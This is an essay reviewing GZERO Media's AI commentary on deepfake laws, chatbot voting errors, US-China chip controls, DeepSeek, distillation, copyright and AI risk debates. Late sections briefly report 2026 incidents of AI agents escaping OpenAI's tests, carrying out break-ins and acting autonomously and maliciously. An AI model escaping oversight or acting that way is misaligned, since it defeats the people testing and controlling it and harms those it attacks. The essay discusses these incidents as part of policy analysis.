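A deepfake can hurt the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the reassuring evidence about elections does not apply to sexual images. GZERO AI covered the subject in early 2024, when sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. Schaake said the vast majority of deepfakes online were pornographic. She was most concerned about teenagers, who don't have Swift's fans to defend them when classmates share such pictures, and noted that the practice had already led to self-harm. She hoped Swift's popularity would finally move Congress to pass a law.

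Five days later, in *Taylor Swift AI images & the rise of the deepfakes problem* (Owen, 2024), Owen blamed the platforms more than the AI tools, as he did a month later in his video on the Online Harms Act. One of the fake images received 45 million views and stayed up for 17 hours, and X's algorithm promoted a hashtag about them. He suggested that platforms might become liable for material their algorithms amplify. He also predicted that information in the election year would be "a mess", and said he would not hold his breath for the United States to act.

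About a year later, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Schaake's hope proved better founded than Owen's pessimism, although the law follows part of Owen's argument by placing a duty on platforms.

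South Korea had gone further in September 2024, when it made even viewing sexual deepfakes illegal, with up to three years in prison. GZERO Media asked American experts whether the United States could do the same. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it a "complete nonstarter" under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution doubted that anyone could fully enforce such a ban, because people can disguise their location online.

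GZERO Media's *Europe’s AI deepfake raid* (2025) covered Operation Cumberland, a police operation in 19 countries against a group accused of distributing AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Europol, the EU's police agency, had identified 273 suspects. GZERO reported 24 arrests, and BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported at least 25. Europol said the lack of specific national legislation had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Nick Reiners, another Eurasia Group analyst, thought police had probably made the arrests under national laws that don't distinguish between real and AI-generated images, and that a planned EU directive would make prosecution easier.

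Sexual deepfakes may also affect politics. Hutson worried that they could deter women from seeking leadership roles. Studies of voters would miss this effect because it would occur before anyone votes, when potential candidates decide not to run.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary part of campaigning. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, published that month, examined everything candidates post on different platforms, not just deepfakes, and found that their use of AI-generated material was rising and often undisclosed. The disclosure rule proposed in 2024 would have covered only television and radio.

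Twenty-one percent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the tools' answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the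 real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said the ordinary web version gave comparable results. In NPR's own test of five chatbots, four listed candidates to vote for when pressed.

These errors may be harder to correct than a robocall. Thousands of people heard the fake Biden message, and officials could warn the public within days, but a wrong deadline given in a private conversation may go unnoticed until the voter arrives too late.

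GZERO AI does not seem to have foreseen this, although there were signs in 2024. That January, election officials and AI researchers put 26 common voting questions to five leading models, and 51% of the 130 answers were inaccurate, according to Quartz. The sample was small and the 2026 study used a different method, so the two figures can't be compared to measure progress. In August, five state election chiefs complained to Musk that Grok was giving false ballot deadlines, according to Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024). X changed the chatbot later that month, according to Fernando (2024). Nover's article on Grok that month was about its pictures.

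Most of the newsletter's election coverage was about people who set out to deceive. It came closest to covering chatbots that mislead voters unintentionally in September 2024, when its list of figures included a poll in which 64% of Americans had little or no confidence in AI's answers to political questions. It reported this as scepticism among voters and did not discuss what would happen if they used chatbots anyway. Owen's video on Air Canada had described a chatbot that unintentionally misstated a rule about airline refunds, but this did not involve elections.

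## US-China competition and control of the leading AI companies

Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best chips. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep those chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China.

The policy rests on the observation that AI models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computing power, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws". If the pattern holds, a government that controls the supply of chips can slow its rivals' AI development. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes how a small team in Biden's White House acted on export controls before most of the world understood what was coming.

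The newsletter presented the case for the controls in *The US, China, and chips*, an interview from the last months of the Biden administration. Nazak Nikakhtar, a partner at a Washington law firm who had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department during Trump's first term, said that China was using AI to oppress its own people and strengthen its army, and that the United States and its allies should not be "complicit".

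Nikakhtar supported the controls but called them "very porous" because companies in third countries helped Chinese buyers get around them. China also had engineers who could make cutting-edge products with technology the rules did not cover, and she took reports of progress at the electronics company Huawei very seriously. Because Chinese law forbids companies there from complying with American security laws, she concluded that any exported technology would end up with the Chinese military. She wanted much broader restrictions on China and looser ones for allies, whose orders could replace the lost Chinese sales.

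Chinese law makes conditions on American export licences hard to enforce, which is a good reason for caution, but that doesn't mean every exported chip reaches the army. A bigger problem is that broader restrictions give Chinese companies more reason to learn to manage with fewer American chips, as one seemed to have done by early 2025.

### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open model that performed about as well as the top models from OpenAI and Google. GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* relayed the company's claim that the computing power had cost $6 million, about a tenth of what Meta had spent on its own model. R1 ranked fourth on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare different models' answers.

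On January 27 the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly 17% of its market value, or $589 billion, a record for a single day. Investors presumably expected Nvidia to sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer. GZERO Media had already run a video in which Owen asked whether the AI boom in share prices was sustainable or a bubble. Trump called the news a "wakeup call" for American industry, but also a "positive" because the model was cheap.

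The newsletter added the caveat "if you take DeepSeek at its word" and pointed out that a company with access to restricted chips might not admit it. The figure also leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, gives about $5.6 million as the rental price of the chips for V3's training. That is plausible for one training run but a poor guide to the cost of building a company that can carry one out.

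In February the newsletter followed up with GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, which quoted five experts. Xiaomeng Lu, geo-technology director at Eurasia Group, said DeepSeek had exposed the limits of the export controls, because regulators had failed to anticipate how the technology would develop. Again, the article does not mention that Eurasia Group owns GZERO. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the controls had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

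Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings thought it would be hard for the United States to keep DeepSeek out because anyone can download an open model, and she doubted that Congress wanted another fight like the one over TikTok. Justin Sherman, founder of Global Cyber Strategies, said that the government already had powers to exclude foreign technology on national security grounds. He warned against basing decisions about their use on the stock market or a panic about China.

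Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was more worried that while Americans competed to build the most powerful model, China might supply the cheap and useful ones that people and companies around the world adopted.

By then NASA, the US Navy and Congress had banned DeepSeek from their devices, and Italy had banned it more widely over data privacy. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers. The article concluded that banning any one app or model would be "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound".

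### Bans and the American lead in late 2026

The newsletter was right about banning models. American companies still lead. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its top three places in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. But the best open models are Chinese, and they are only months behind. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), Bremmer said that many startups already used Chinese models because they were cheaper and increasingly competitive. This is close to what Winter-Levy expected, and an American ban on DeepSeek would not have stopped customers in other countries from using its models.

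The export controls, which the article's experts criticised but its conclusion did not cover, are harder to judge, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would be to American ones today if their developers had been able to buy any chips they wanted. The controls have had some effect. In spring 2025 the Chinese server maker H3C warned that it might run out of Nvidia's H20, the most powerful AI chip that Chinese companies could then legally buy. The full title of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* includes the phrase "Chip Bans Aren't Working", which is too simple if it means that the controls have had no effect.

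Some chips do get past the controls, as Nikakhtar said. Huang told senators on December 3 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia says it has complied with the rules. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also suggests that Chinese companies still need the chips.

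Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the benefit of the stronger model's computing power without any chips crossing a border. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

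Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stricter chip rules would not be enough to restore the American lead. Restoring it would also depend in large part on whether the American companies can detect and block such use of their models.

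### Who controls the companies

GZERO AI's presenters thought governments had far too little power over what American companies do at home, though export controls give Washington some power over what they sell abroad.

Schaake's argument for binding rules on foundation models came out during a crisis at OpenAI that showed how weak a company's internal checks can be. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. The board had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, but it could not enforce its decision against employees and investors.

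She made the broader case a year later in GZERO Media's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, an interview about her book *The Tech Coup*. She said technology companies now make decisions about civil liberties, health care and border controls that public institutions with a democratic mandate used to make. She blamed both Democrats and Republicans for leaving the industry alone. She accepted that regulation might sometimes reduce innovation, but said it could also encourage it, as environmental goals had done for electric cars.

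In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse Nazis because of an attempt to correct for racial bias. Schaake asked how much control the engineers had over their own model and whether companies should be deciding how to represent people at all. After the Princeton workshop on open and closed models, she described a possible remedy in which governments would require independent assessment of the most advanced models while they are still in research. Companies would then have less reason to rush out a model for fear that a competitor would be faster. This looks like the right stage for oversight because the AI agents behind the 2026 break-ins were still being tested, so a check just before release would have come too late.

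### Owen on Bengio and Trump

Owen took up the subject of AI companies through Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. At All In, a conference in Montreal, startup founders and officials talked about what AI would do for the economy. According to GZERO Media's summary of Owen's video, Bengio talked about existential risk, called for cautious public policy and warned that AI research tended to put power before safety. Owen remained sceptical of some of the hype. He gave Bengio's warning a whole episode despite his earlier doubts about regulating existential risk.

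The newsletter had also reported the opposite view in *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?*, which covered a study from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The study found that ChatGPT could not acquire new skills without human help and concluded that it posed no existential threat. That conclusion doesn't follow, because developers can give each new model skills that the last one lacked, and a model that learned to hack in training can do damage without teaching itself anything new.

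After the 2024 election, Owen made a longer video, GZERO Media's *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?*, about five worries he had heard from people working on technology and democracy in Britain and Europe. They expected political and corporate power to merge, so that the interests of a few companies would become those of the US government. Elon Musk's businesses and defence contractors such as Palantir and Anduril would gain, while companies out of favour with the new administration might run into trouble.

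They also expected Trump to use trade agreements to stop other countries from regulating American technology. Owen predicted that Canada would give way on measures such as its digital services tax and that few countries would adopt new digital policies during Trump's term. He also thought Europe was very unlikely to enforce its Digital Services Act against X. Canada dropped the tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. But the European Commission fined X €120 million that December, and Canada's Safe Social Media Act is the kind of new policy that Owen thought unlikely.

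Owen also feared that universities would abandon disinformation researchers under political pressure, just when their work mattered most. He thought the same pressures might lead countries to build their own communications infrastructure, since one man now owned a major social network and dominated satellite broadband.

Owen was least certain about AI, which he called "a bit of a mystery", though he expected the administration to favour unregulated markets. He thought Musk, who had once called for AI regulation, was now more likely to see AI as a cheap replacement for government workers.

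### Training data and copyright

Owen and Azhar disagreed about the data the companies use to train their models. In another video, Owen described a "historic land grab" for all the data humanity has ever created. He said that companies scrape the public internet and that anything a person has posted there is almost certainly in the training data of at least one model.

Azhar thought copyright law kept too much material out of reach. When Kendrick asked about the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, Azhar replied that copyright had always been a compromise and that it mainly benefited big publishers with legal teams. He said it had worked reasonably well a century ago but now obstructed research and the exchange of knowledge. He gave the example of Zambia, which has too few doctors to train many more. AI tutors could improve education there and for billions of people elsewhere, he argued,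 but the models behind them depend on a great deal of copyrighted material.

The example is a good argument for letting developers use the material, but not for letting them use it for free. A system of compulsory licences, like the ones that let radio stations play music for a set fee, could allow the tutors and still pay the writers. Azhar was right that strict copyright protects large publishers, but loosening it would shift much of their bargaining power to even larger AI companies, which worried Owen. A licence fee also wouldn't satisfy a person who never wanted a company to use their family photographs.

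### Bremmer on the United States and China

By 2026 GZERO's AI commentary came mostly from Bremmer, who was pessimistic about US-China cooperation. In February he told an audience at the Munich Security Conference that there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI (GZERO Media, 2026). In August he warned that AI and semiconductors were moving faster than diplomacy and making decoupling, the separation of the two economies, more likely (GZERO Media, 2026). *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (GZERO Media, 2026), from September 28, describes the two countries as heading towards confrontation instead of cooperation.

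The US and China could still reach an agreement on AI despite their distrust. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the Trump administration was right to put AI on the agenda for the president's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Xi visited the White House four days before Bremmer's September video. The Americans and the Soviets limited their nuclear arsenals without trusting each other, partly because satellites let each side count the other's missiles. Sebastian Mallaby, the host of the CFR podcast on chip bans, hoped that AI negotiators could learn from that history. They would first need something comparable to count, and large data centres are probably a better candidate than models, which anyone can copy.

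Bremmer was more positive about Pax Silica, a US initiative to strengthen supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. He called it "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), but he doubted that Washington should tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology, because many governments already feared depending too much on the United States and Trump's policies might not last. Nikakhtar's interview contains the best reply, which is that companies in partner countries that trade freely with both sides can pass restricted technology on to China. An alliance that demands nothing of its members would therefore leave the controls as easy to evade as before.

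### Predictions of doom

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and introduced many people to "p(doom)", the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. Leading researchers put theirs at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here".

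Bremmer (2026), in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, noted that the answer to whether AI will kill us all depends on whom you ask and when. In GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), he argued that AI probably won't end the world on its own, and that the greater risk may be that it helps people trigger a catastrophe they can't control. He made the same argument on a panel at the UN General Assembly, which GZERO Media published as *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026). In an earlier column, GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?*, he called human misuse the real catastrophic threat, but advised governments to prepare for the worst because nobody knows what AI will be able to do.

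Ranking misuse first has some merit, because people who want to do harm already exist and a capable model could help them without having any aims of its own. But the summer's incidents count against treating misuse as the main danger. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests did so without a criminal directing them, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which resemble the rogue agents that some researchers fear.

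The researchers' percentages are personal judgements, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions to check them against. Bremmer's ranking of the risks is also a judgement, and he has less direct knowledge of the models than Hubinger does.

In October, Bremmer returned to the companies in GZERO Media's *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026), which discussed Altman's comment that the public must accept some harm from AI because the benefits outweigh it. Altman has a point, since societies accept deaths from cars and side effects from medicines. But governments wrote licensing, safety and liability laws for these products, and the manufacturers did not decide alone how much harm was acceptable.

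### Can Washington slow the companies down?

In November Bremmer interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former special adviser on AI in Biden's White House. GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026) summarizes the core of their discussion as the urgent need for stronger regulation and the difficulty of slowing down while racing China. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026) also covers what winning would mean and how democracies could compete without sacrificing their values.

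In an essay for Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Tantum Collins argued that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits", and that this could erode or even end US dominance. They called for a "grand bargain" between the technology companies and the government. Owen's first worry about Trump is a serious objection to this bargain. It might give the government more say over the companies, but the government will also find it harder to punish them if it depends on a few of them to beat China.

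Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the premise of the race, and in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* he called the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, but they mostly control content and are weak evidence that Beijing would delay a more powerful model. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, raised a different objection on GZERO's television programme in October 2025, saying that the United States beat China to social media and that it made the country "radically weaker". Harris sees the real contest as one over who applies and governs technology better (GZERO Media, 2025).

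Even in a race with China, a strong lead may let the US regulate AI companies, because a country that is some months ahead can spend part of that time on testing and still be ahead. Export controls may therefore provide time for safety work as well as military advantage. The argument fails if the lead is much shorter than it looks, or if distillation lets Chinese developers catch up whenever American developers pause.

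Bremmer objected in July that unilateral regulation would be ineffective because startups can turn to Chinese models. An American law could cover any model offered in the United States, whatever its origin, much as the EU AI Act does in Europe. It would be hard to apply to open models that startups download and run on their own computers, the problem Wirtschafter raised about DeepSeek. But those open models are not the most powerful, and the models that broke out of their tests in 2026 belonged to American companies.

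China is only part of the reason those companies hurry. Axios notes that they also face pressure from shareholders, investors and one another. Fortune describes a belief inside the industry that no rival will act as responsibly, so the responsible company should get there first. This resembles the argument about China, but while Washington cannot make rules for Beijing, it could bind all the American companies at once, so that none fell behind the others by taking more time over safety.
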